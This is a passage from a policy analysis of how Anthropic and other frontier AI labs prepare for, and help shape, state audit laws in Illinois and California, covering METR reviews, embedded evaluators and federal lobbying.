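Anthropic's work with METR comes closest to preparing in stages. METR first reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, then received much broader access in October 2026. The reviews would have taught Anthropic which documents outsiders ask for and how to share confidential material safely, which would both help with an audit. The theory predicts that a lab will expand such work as a law becomes more secure. Anthropic did expand it after Illinois acted, but says it did so because its models are growing more powerful and stronger models need harder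 risk assessments.

A gradual approach also makes sense when testing methods are changing. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* raises the concern that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods used to evaluate them. A lab that fixed every detail of its 2028 audit now might have to redo the technical parts, but it would still benefit from deciding who can see what, since those arrangements should outlast any particular test.

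### Shaping the rules while preparing

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the Illinois bill. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* took this as a sign that frontier companies did not expect compliance to be onerous. If so, K in the two-period model is small, and the penalties for waiting should more easily outweigh the savings. Transformer also argues that stronger state laws make safety campaigners less willing to accept a weak federal replacement. By supporting an audit requirement in Illinois, the two companies may have made any federal law more likely to include one, which would keep their spending on auditors from being wasted.

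Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026) reported on 10 June that Anthropic wanted Congress to leave state laws in place unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks. Anthropic also asked for compulsory independent tests of the most powerful models. Three months later, it announced its embedded evaluators, a means of providing outside scrutiny.

In November Amodei proposed a federal law with five elements. Anthropic had already begun work close to two of them: testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. The other three are compulsory risk assessments, limits on how fast AI systems may improve themselves, and a slower pace of frontier development. If Congress adopted the proposal, Anthropic would have a head start over any lab that had not yet embedded evaluators.

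Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's share filing as a promise to host evaluators even if no other lab does, but to slow down only if the whole industry does. A company might take that position to burden its competitors, or because it sincerely feared the risks but thought that slowing down alone would only hand the lead to a less careful rival. Anthropic was willing to pay for evaluators before its competitors had to, which is some evidence of sincerity, although the cost is small compared with its revenue.

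The safety framework is the clearest sign that a lab's early work can shape the rules. Anthropic was the first of the six labs to publish one, the others followed, and SB 53 then required large developers to have one. Anthropic had less to change when the law arrived, although it was not preparing for a state law in 2023. Methods for auditing a lab are still unsettled, so the terms Anthropic agrees with METR and Accenture could influence California's criteria for verification organisations, due by January 2028, before Illinois receives its first audit report.
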